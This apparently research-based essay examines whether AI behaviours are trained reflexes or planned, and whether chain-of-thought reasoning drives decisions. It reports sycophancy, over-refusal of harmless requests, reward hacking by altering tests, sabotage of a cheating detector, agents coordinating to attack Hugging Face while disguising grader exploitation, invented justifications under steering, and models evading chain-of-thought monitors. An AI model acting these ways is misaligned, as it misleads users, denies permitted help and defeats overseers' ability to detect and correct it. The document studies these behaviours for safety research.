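An agent can regain goal-directed control only if it once had it. Reward training can produce an internal planner in a network with no search program or explicit model of its world. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) identifies such a planner in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish, so planning ahead helps.

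The agent's network runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. Bush and colleagues trained probes on the network's activity at each square of the board to predict from which side the agent would next step onto that square and in which direction it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions from the network's activity usually traced a connected route from each box to a target.

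The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and in some examples the agent dropped a blocked route and formed a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans became more accurate. The agent began to solve more puzzles with this extra time at about the point in training when the plans became readable.

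To check that the agent acts on these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They then steered the agent by adding the probes' vectors to its activity, so that it represented the short route as unused and the long one as planned. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels. It did so in 28% to 34% when they added random vectors of similar size to test the effect of disturbance alone. Steering it to move a box along the longer route worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

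This is strong evidence that the agent plans. After training on 250 million moves, it had still not replaced planning with direct responses, probably because it kept meeting new puzzles. Hanna and Corrado's agents, which did learn to stop thinking, had only ten positions to master.

However, an agent that plans may still fail a devaluation test. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the Sokoban agent changes its plan when walls appear or disappear. But its input does not include the value of finishing a puzzle, so it would presumably keep planning how to reach the targets if they became worthless. Conversely, an agent with a successor representation can pass the test without planning.

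### Devaluing the wrong outcome

The devaluation test also depends on the experimenter knowing which outcome the agent pursues. Research on goal misgeneralisation shows that the experimenter can easily be wrong about this, because an agent can learn a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved it elsewhere, and the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and missed the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the effect and found that varying the coin's position within just the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere.

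Making the coin worthless would not be a fair test of whether the original agent acts from habit. The agent would keep running to the right, but it steers around enemies and obstacles on the way, so it may be pursuing the end of the level. The test would have to make the end of the level worthless instead. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that such an agent's internal activity doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, changing the coin's value could hardly affect the agent, however flexible it was otherwise.

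An agent can also rely on a cue that merely accompanied a step towards its goal. In one game in *Bad Habits* (2023), the agent picks up a key at the start of a corridor and opens a door at the end. Because it always passes the key on its way, it can treat its position as a sign that it has the key, without checking. This works on the usual route, but such an agent would still head for the door if it were placed nearby without the key, even though it couldn't open it.

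Language model agents show a weaker form of this. In the grid puzzles of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent that needed a key to reach its goal collected it and succeeded every time. When the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and in a maze with two paths, one of them containing the key, it did so in 67.3%. The researchers conjecture that the model learned to associate keys with progress, as is usual in games, and that the goal in the prompt does not always suppress this association. An easy next step would be to devalue the key by telling the agent that it opens nothing, then see whether the agent still goes out of its way to collect it.

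## Which behaviours of deployed language models look like trained reflexes?

Researchers built the puzzle in which the agent picked up a useless key, and they could change it at will. Evidence about deployed language models is less clear, because developers rarely publish what they rewarded, and outsiders can see only that a behaviour is common and unwelcome. The behaviours most likely to be trained reflexes are agreeing with the user, refusing harmless requests, repeating certain words and formats, and cheating on automatically scored tasks.

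### Agreeing with the user

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's main models at the time, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

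OpenAI combines several reward signals and chooses how much each one counts. It believes that the changes in this update together weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

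honest reply: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering reply: 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest reply scores higher overall as long as w is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores honesty higher.

A small user trial before the launch did not reveal the problem. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well in them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released it.

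OpenAI knows what it rewarded, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and published no figures. The update also included changes involving memory and newer data, which may have contributed. Isolating the effect of the ratings would require comparing two versions of the model that differ only in whether they were trained on those ratings, and OpenAI reports no such comparison.

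Some evidence suggests the behaviour could be overridden. Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions in the model's context), and it says this mitigated much of the damage. GPT-4o also answered without first writing a chain of thought, but it may still have compared possible replies internally. Nobody has published a test of whether this version would have kept flattering a user after learning that flattery no longer earned approval, or whether it could have explained why it agreed.

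### Refusing harmless requests

*Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that one of Anthropic's earlier assistants often refused controversial questions, and after an objectionable request it could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic traced this to the people who compared the assistant's replies, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests.

A model can learn to refuse harmless requests even if training never rewards it for doing so. If the training data contain many harmful requests and few harmless ones that resemble them, a model that refuses both scores almost as well as one that tells them apart. *XSTest* (2023) tests for this with 250 harmless questions, many of which contain alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the questions outright with its standard system prompt, but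 only about one in seven without it. Much of the behaviour therefore came from the system prompt and was easy to reduce.

Some over-refusal may even be the best response to the reward. Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless request earns B, a harmful answer costs C, and a refusal earns nothing. A model that puts the probability of harm at p should refuse when

p > B / (B + C)

If C is nine times B, a model should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above 10%, so even a model that weighed every case carefully would refuse many harmless requests. This can't explain why a model refuses to say how to kill a Python process, since the chance of harm is practically zero. The word "kill" may be triggering that refusal directly, which would be closer to a reflex than anything in the GPT-4o case. But refusal rates don't show what happens inside the model, so it is still an assumption that the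 model refuses without deliberating. It is also an assumption that the refusal is insensitive to outcomes and that the model can't report what triggered it, because XSTest measures neither.

### Recurring words and formats

Of these behaviours, OpenAI's models' habit of mentioning goblins has the best-documented reward. OpenAI argues that the models didn't simply pick up an internet trend, because a general trend would have spread the creatures more evenly across ChatGPT instead of concentrating them in the Nerdy personality. A search of GPT-5.5's training data found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

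When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Retiring a personality doesn't change an existing model's weights, so many of the mentions must have depended on the Nerdy instructions. This is evidence that a cue encouraged the behaviour, but it doesn't establish any of the four properties.

Reward can also favour a format. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the improvement in reward during training came from longer replies, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the gains from ordinary reward training. The experiments are good evidence that reward can make models long-winded, but they do not test any of the four properties. A model that has learned to write at length because length was rewarded may still keep its answer short when a user asks.

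Researchers have also looked for recurring patterns in the chain of thought, where reasoning models often write things like "Wait, did I miss anything?" In *Towards Understanding the Cognitive Habits of Large Reasoning Models*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 16 habits, including persisting, thinking flexibly and finding humour, from a framework that describes successful human problem-solvers. For each habit, they assembled 25 tasks that should bring it out without mentioning it. They gave the tasks to 13 reasoning models and to three ordinary models told to think before answering.

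Another language model then judged whether each chain of thought showed the intended habit. The researchers made it quote a supporting sentence before giving its verdict, to discourage it from inventing evidence. DeepSeek-R1 showed "responding with wonderment and awe" on only 8 of the 25 tasks for that habit. Developers supplied only a summary of the reasoning for some models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, so the counts for those models may be too low.

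"Habit" here means a pattern that recurs across tasks, and recurrence is not one of the four properties. The patterns appear in written reasoning, so they can hardly show that the model acts without deliberating. The habits should also have helped on the tasks used. A test of insensitivity would need tasks where a habit doesn't help, such as a problem whose answer the model knows has been verified, with a penalty for every further check. Dong and colleagues did not ask the models to suppress their habits or report on them. They found that the models used different habits on different tasks, which suggests some flexibility.

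They also gave five of the reasoning models 200 requests for harmful help. In Qwen3-32B, "taking responsible risks" appeared in the reasoning behind 47% of harmful responses and 19% of harmless ones. This association could help people monitor a model, but it doesn't show that the habit causes the harm. A model working out how to carry out a dangerous request may simply have more reason to discuss risks than one about to refuse.

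### Exploiting the grader

Developers often reward coding models for passing automatic tests, which a model can sometimes do without solving the problem. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models from several developers that tried to raise their scores by altering the tests or the scoring code, or by getting hold of an existing solution. Reward for passing tests is a plausible cause, but this is an inference, because METR saw the cheating in its own tests and not in the developers' training.

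A participant in a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated one of METR's tasks with OpenAI's o3. The model had to train another model but could cheat by copying a finished one. It cheated in all ten runs. Explicitly forbidding copying did not help, but a one-line warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. If the warning had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

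The behaviour therefore persisted despite one kind of instruction but gave way to a warning about its consequences, the opposite of what one would expect from a habit. The warning resembles outcome devaluation because it means that a high score obtained by cheating will be worth nothing. But it also labels the behaviour as cheating, and that label alone may have discouraged it. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could describe copying as cheating without threatening disqualification.

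Learning to cheat on one kind of task can also make a model behave worse elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with rewards on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also worsened on a range of other tests. Half of its responses to a question about its goals contained reasoning about hiding malicious aims. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases, and the resulting tool was 65% as effective as one from a model that had not learned to cheat.

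This is strong evidence that rewarded cheating can spread, although the researchers had made cheating easier to discover by supplying the documents. It spread much further than the goblins did, because sabotage and hidden aims share no obvious cue or wording with a rigged coding test. Some of the new behaviour involved reasoning about what to hide, so the result does not show that the model acted without deliberation.

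### A planned attack on a scorer

The most elaborate known case of grader exploitation began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

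METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. Submitting those flags would have earned full marks, but the agents had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. They therefore spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and to make their cheating look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for more information.

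Many of the agents looked for another method because they expected the obvious one to fail, whereas a reflex to cheat would have led them to submit the flags as soon as they had them. One agent prepared an experiment on the scorer that would run when it submitted its own work. In its reasoning, it estimated the possible benefit of one version at less than 5% and the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20%, and it deleted the experiment minutes before submitting. Another agent, which coordinated many of the others, seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when a search turned up no connection to the programs it wanted to replace, although its record ends soon afterwards.

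Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave reasons that involved learning about or gaining access to the scorer. An AI system classified these reasons, and METR had no time to check the results closely. The reasons agents wrote may also differ from what caused their actions. Still, the agents divided up work, ran experiments and revised their plans over several days, which is hard to explain without some form of planning.

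Agents often took on a role in a joint project without deliberating much about whether it would help their own task. They also seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their chain of thought, even while they worked to disguise their actions. METR suggests that training may have produced this unconcern, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought. If so, an assumption learned in training shaped the agents' plans without their examining it.

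Resistance to override is harder to judge. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent declined to join, and another dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner when a fellow agent objected. Nobody tested whether a direct order from a person would have stopped the rest. The agents could often describe what they were doing and why, but METR did not check those descriptions against the agents' internal activity.

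METR also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes only about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Reward could well have produced a tendency to seek high scores by any means, but the agents pursued those scores through planning, so training out one method of cheating might only lead them to look for another.

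### Imitation as a rival explanation

A language model's training text includes descriptions of flatterers, cautious officials, fantasy enthusiasts and hackers, so it could behave like any of them by continuing a familiar kind of text, even if reward never trained it to respond that way to a cue. Schulz and Scheuber consider this the most serious rival to claims that a language model shares a psychological process with people. In a study they use as an example, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after a prompt describing a traumatic event and fell after a relaxation exercise. The model may have been in an anxious state, or it may have given the answers that usually follow such a story. They audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this second explanation.

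*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) found that large models tended towards sycophancy, repeating a user's stated opinions back to them, even before any reward training. Thumbs-up ratings may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency. Training text can also make models resemble each other. Dong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model reasoned in nearly the same words about how to reply to a struggling student. They suggest, as one possible cause, that training data collected from the internet contained the output of earlier models.

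Imitation alone explains the goblins less well. The models had already been trained on plenty of fantasy before reward training, yet goblins became more common during it. But the model could still be imitating a character, even if OpenAI is right that it wasn't copying an internet trend. Rewarding a playful style may have made the model more likely to play a nerdy enthusiast, the kind of character who mentions goblins.

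The Hugging Face agents also sometimes wrote like players in an online game, mentioning "permadeath" and sacrificing themselves for the collective. They may have learned this language, and even the idea of a collective, from their training text. Their planning would still be real, because an agent can use a learned role to choose actions and revise them when they fail.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that reward and imitation can work together. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat, but most of the spread to other bad conduct disappeared. The same behaviour was rewarded with or without this instruction, but the instruction changed whether cheating marked the model as a rule-breaking character. A simple link between cue and response would not predict that this should matter.

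## Is the visible reasoning making the decision, or following it?

The reasons the Hugging Face agents wrote down may have led them to attack, or may have justified a choice they had already made. The same doubt arises whenever a model writes a chain of thought before it acts. In pre-commitment, the final answer is fixed before the model writes any reasoning, and the reasoning only explains the decision.

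Researchers usually test this in two steps. First, they train a probe to predict the model's eventual decision from its internal activity just before the reasoning begins. Then they steer that activity towards the opposite decision and see whether the action changes and how the model justifies it.

### Choosing whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied both steps to a simple choice. A model receives a request and a list of tools, which are programs it can call, such as a weather service. It can call a tool or reply without one, for example to ask for missing information. The researchers tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two collections of requests, When2Call and BFCL.

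They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model calls a tool than to a random case where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Before the first token of reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both collections.

The scores dipped early in the reasoning and were close to 1 by the end. The decision the probe read before the reasoning matched the one it read afterwards more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the first reading was wrong or the model changed its decision while reasoning.

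For steering, they used the difference between the average activity before reasoning in cases where the model went on to call a tool and in cases where it didn't. They pushed the model towards using a tool or away from it, each time on 100 new requests where it would normally have done the opposite. With the strongest push, the decision changed in these proportions of cases:

| Model | Requests | Pushed towards a tool | Pushed away from a tool |
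|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 79% | 58% |

As a control, they used a vector that came from an unrelated true-or-false task and disturbed the activity by a similar amount. It changed no decisions, so the disturbance alone can't explain the results.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was set_volume. Normally the model replied that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards using a tool, it again noted that set_volume only changes the volume, but then reasoned that the user might want to play the song and that this was the available function. It set the volume to 100. In another example, the model normally used a search tool to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton. When pushed away from using a tool, it wrote almost three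 times as much, questioned whether the city's name needed a state after it, and asked the user for more details.

Such excuses were common. Pushing Qwen3-4B towards calling tools changed 62 of its decisions on When2Call. Two other language models classified the reasoning in each case and agreed on 58. In 53 of those, the reasoning supported the call with invented facts, settings or user wishes. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it.

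These results show that the direction found before the reasoning can affect the decision. They don't show that the model had already decided, because the researchers kept adding the direction while the model wrote its reasoning and chose its action. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned. On When2Call, the strongest steering towards tools changed 62% of decisions with reasoning on and 29% with it off. If the reasoning only followed a decision already made, switching it off should have made little difference. The steering may have worked partly by biasing the reasoning, which then led the model to a different action.

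### What the request already gives away

Suppose a user asks about the weather in Paris and the model has a weather tool. Anyone who reads the request can predict that the model will call the tool, and so can a probe, because the model's activity reflects the words it has just read. Researchers can check for this with a text baseline, a simple classifier given only the words of the prompt. If it predicts the decision about as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is little evidence that the model has decided anything. The main results of Esakkiraja and colleagues don't include this baseline, so it's unclear how much of their high scores came from obvious requests.

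In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a task in which an assistant follows a conversation between several people and must decide whether to speak now, perhaps to correct a mistake, or stay silent. They compared the standard version of Qwen3-8B, which reasoned before deciding, with a version they had fine-tuned to give its decision immediately.

| Version of the model | AUROC from the text alone | From activity before any reasoning | From activity after reasoning |
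|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Answers directly | 0.621 | 0.997 | no reasoning |

For the version that reasoned, the probe's small advantage over the text baseline was within the margin of error. Its score was still about level with the baseline three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and rose only near the end. The final 0.976 is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the model may have written down what it is about to do, and the probe can detect that. The version that answered directly had to produce its decision as the next token, so it is unsurprising that the probe could read it.

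The test used short reconstructed conversations. In full conversations, the activity before reasoning contained some information about the decision that the text baseline missed, though much less than the activity after reasoning did. The low score therefore doesn't apply to models that reason in general.

Even when a probe clearly beats the text baseline, the model may not have decided yet. The probe may be detecting considerations that will later settle the decision, just as a hospital receptionist who reads patients' notes can often predict which of them will be sent for an X-ray before the doctor has decided. Mendi and Bent found that, before the reasoning began, a probe could tell which of five kinds of help a conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition, about half the time, compared with a fifth by guessing. At that point, the model's activity already contained information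 about the situation, but its decision to speak was still hardly readable.

They also tested whether the reasoning affected the decision. Cutting it off halfway changed 28% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40%. Without proper reasoning this model tends to speak almost every time, so much of the effect of cutting it short comes from disrupting the usual format. But in about 12 or 13 of every hundred decisions, keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved a choice that filler would have changed, so the reasoning had a modest influence.

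### Answers that the model can still give up

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for pre-committed answers in five models that developers had trained to follow instructions, but not specifically to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds. For example, they had to judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible, or whether a statement about the order of three objects followed from the clues. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the models:

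| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning | Answers that changed when dots replaced the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% |
| Judging sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% |

The probe predicted the model's answers best on tasks where reasoning added nothing to accuracy, and worst where it added most. That makes sense if the model works out logic problems as it writes but can spot an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, straight away. However, a predictable answer can still depend on the reasoning. On the sports questions, the probe predicted the answers very well, yet about half of the correct answers tested changed when the reasoning was missing.

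The researchers also replaced the models' reasoning with a slightly altered version that implied the wrong answer. On the anachronism questions, this changed between 52% and 78% of answers, depending on the model, even though the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. The models evidently had an answer ready before they reasoned, but they often gave it up when the altered reasoning implied a different one. An answer that is ready early is therefore not necessarily hard to override, and the same is true of a skilled typist's keystrokes. Most of what researchers call pre-commitment may be a strong default of this kind.

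When Cox and colleagues steered models towards wrong answers, the reasoning went wrong in several ways. Sometimes the model invented a premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Sometimes it stated the facts correctly but drew a conclusion that contradicted them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In that case, the written reasoning can't have changed the answer. But these researchers, too, steered the model all the way to the end, so the steering may have acted directly on the answer.

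They then repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason. The probe still scored above 0.9 on anachronisms, but steering along its direction had hardly more effect than steering in a random direction. So a probe can predict an answer from activity that has little control over what the model does. Esakkiraja and colleagues could steer their reasoning models, so the result doesn't hold for every model and task.

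### Reasoning that defends a hint

Motivated reasoning defends an answer the model adopted for some other, unstated reason. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) produced it by giving three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer A. They counted a model's reasoning as motivated if it chose A only when it had seen the hint, and as merely agreeing with the hint if it chose A either way. They left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint, so a reader might be unable to distinguish the two cases from the text alone.

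GPT-5-nano, a small language model, read each full chain of thought and judged which kind it was. Probes that used only the activity of the model being studied before it began reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and probes that used the activity at the end of the reasoning did better. The early probes had an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.82 when they also had to handle cases where the model would ignore the hint. A stronger reader than GPT-5-nano might have come closer to the probes that used the activity at the end.

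Another probe predicted which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen3-8B on one set of exam questions, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, little better than chance in the middle, and 95% at the end. Information about the hint may therefore have returned as the model approached its answer, without ever appearing in the visible reasoning. But this experiment involved no steering, so it can't show that this information changed the answer.

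### Reasoning after the answer has settled

A model may also reach its answer early in the reasoning and keep writing as if it were still undecided. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call this performative reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, both much larger than the models in the steering experiments. At different points in the reasoning, they read the answer with a probe, forced the model to answer immediately, or asked another model to infer the answer from the text so far.

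On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that often need only recall, the probe could identify the final answer far earlier than the model reading the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that take several steps, the reasoning looked more genuine. Stopping the model once the probe predicted the answer with high confidence cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Some of the doubt in the text was genuine. The model backtracked or had a sudden insight almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large change in the likely answer.

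*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that a model's answer settles in a sharp transition, often in a single step. Before that transition, cutting off the reasoning or changing the numbers in it affected the answer, and models often revised their first guesses. Afterwards, models hedged and checked their work, but the probability of the answer barely changed. Up to 87% of the reasoning came after the answer had settled. How far into the reasoning the answer settled depended mainly on the model family and less on the difficulty of the task.

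This seems to conflict with the difference Boppana and colleagues found between easy and difficult questions. Part of the explanation may be how much a model writes after settling on an answer. Suppose two models both settle on an answer after 500 tokens. If one stops at 1,000 tokens and the other at 4,000, then 50% of the first model's reasoning and 87.5% of the second's comes after the decision, although the problem was equally hard for both. A model that has learned to recheck everything will look more performative on this measure.

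Rechecking may also be useful even when the answer stays the same. A working check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but so does a step that has no influence on it. A researcher could tell the two apart by planting an error before the check and seeing whether the model corrects it.

### When written reasoning does real work

A question's difficulty is a useful guide to whether written reasoning matters, but only because models are less likely to reach the answer to a difficult question without writing. Difficulty also depends on the model: a larger model, or one with internalised reasoning, may be able to answer in a single pass a question that a small model has to work through.

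Reasoning also does not always help when the immediate answer is wrong. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The user has to drive, since the car must be there. In 210 runs with various instructions, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. With reasoning switched on, it still recommended walking in at least 85% of the sampled runs under every set of instructions. In one run, its reasoning mentioned the question of where the car was but moved on without settling it.

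Reasoning may have corrected a few answers, as nine of the ten correct ones came with reasoning switched on. Jo also used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. It examined six runs that ended with "drive", and in five of them its reading shortly before the recommendation was "walk". This suggests reasoning can occasionally overturn a default answer late on. But the sample is tiny, and the tool's success depended heavily on how Jo worded the question.

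How much reasoning improves a model's results on a given kind of task is a better guide to its influence on the decision than how difficult the task is. Anyone can measure the improvement by switching the reasoning off. But the improvement doesn't show how strong the influence is, because reasoning can strongly influence a decision and make it worse. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that control cars and robots. When they replaced a model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning, its navigation score fell from 72% to 12%, so the written text did affect its actions. Yet models they trained to choose the action first and explain it afterwards performed better than those that reasoned first.

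Mendi and Bent found a similar trade-off. Their fine-tuned model, which answered directly, missed 8% of the occasions when it should have spoken, compared with 58% for the standard model with reasoning. The two spoke unnecessarily at fairly similar rates (28% and 23%, respectively). When made to reason, the fine-tuned model performed worse than the standard one. A developer who wants the best decisions may therefore train away the reasoning that an inspector would want to read.

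### What a reader of the reasoning can catch

Reading a model's reasoning is most likely to catch misconduct that the model can't carry out without writing. The attack on Hugging Face was of this kind, because it took days of planning and the agents could coordinate only by writing to each other.

A reader can also catch a bad justification by checking it against the facts. For example, a reader who knows that a volume tool can't play a song will notice the mistake if the model justifies using it to play one, whether or not that reasoning caused the action. But the reader can't tell from the text that somebody steered the model, or that training gave it a strong tendency to use tools.

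Influences that leave no trace in the text are harder to catch. If a model agrees with a user and gives sound arguments, a reader can't tell whether it would have agreed with the opposite view. Similarly, if the word "kill" triggers a refusal and the model then gives a sensible-sounding reason, a reader can't tell that the word caused it. The simplest test is to change the suspected cue and run the model again, which is how Mirtaheri and Belkin identified motivated reasoning. This doesn't require access to the model's internal activity, but someone has to suspect the right cue.

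Measuring internal activity is most useful when an inspector can't repeat the situation, or wants a warning before the model acts. But a probe may fail on text unlike its training data. Mendi and Bent found that a probe trained on their short conversations did little better than chance on full ones.

Developers might instead train models to rely more on the reasoning they write. Mendi and Bent tried this by giving a model extra reward when a correct decision depended on its having completed its reasoning. The model's decisions did not become more dependent on the content of the reasoning. The researchers suspect that the model could earn the extra reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, regardless of its content.

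### Monitorability of GPT-6 Astra

The monitorability of a chain of thought is how well a person or another model can detect what a model is doing by reading it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra scored significantly lower than Sol at most output lengths. A model that writes less gives a monitor less to read, but shorter outputs alone are unlikely to explain a gap that appears at most lengths.

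OpenAI also tested whether models of Astra's class could evade its monitors. Its safety overview reports that they could under adversarial conditions, largely in tests that instructed the model to do so. Those tests give little evidence of how often the model would try without being told. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the probe experiments, in which the reasoning text mattered least on tasks that models could do without it.

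Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controllability, which is roughly how well a model can shape its written reasoning on request, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is right, Astra is much better at leaving things out of its written reasoning when told to. Forkast also reports that Astra repeats some of its internal computation before writing, as a looped model does. Unless the repetition is slight, this is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI chief scientist's statement about the depth of the company's models.

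OpenAI's evaluations found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, but a monitor reading Astra's reasoning would also be less likely to detect a violation. Gizmodo notes that a 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI has since added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. To the extent that these monitors rely on the chain of thought, they will be weakest on quick decisions that the model can make without writing much.

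## What can a language model report about its own processing, and what runs without that access?

A model that decides without writing anything down must still compute the decision internally. Some of that activity may be available for report and reasoning, which is what conscious access means, and some may not. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic describe a method, inspired by a theory about people, for telling the two apart.

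Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as many specialised systems, such as those for vision, movement and language, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all these systems can access, so that a person can reason with it and use it for many different tasks. The workspace holds very little at a time, and most processing, such as keeping one's balance, happens outside it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary on the Anthropic study, they add that the workspace also reaches the systems that produce speech, which is why people can usually put conscious information into words.

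### Finding the words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for internal activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. Let h be the list of numbers at layer ℓ and token position t. If one of these numbers changes slightly, the numbers in the final layer change too, at that token and at later ones. The researchers averaged these effects into a table for each layer:

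J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The fraction is the rate at which final-layer activity at position t′ changes with activity at layer ℓ and position t. The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Mathematicians call a table of such rates a Jacobian, so the method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

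Here J_ℓ · h estimates what h will contribute to the final layer, and norm rescales the result. W_U, the model's own matrix, turns final-layer activity into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a list of words.

The averaging matters because activity can lead to a word in one passage for reasons specific to that passage. Averaging leaves the model's general readiness to say the word, and the word may appear in the list even if the model never writes it.

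Each token has its own direction v in the model's activity. The J-space consists of all the activity that a few of these directions can make up:

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k

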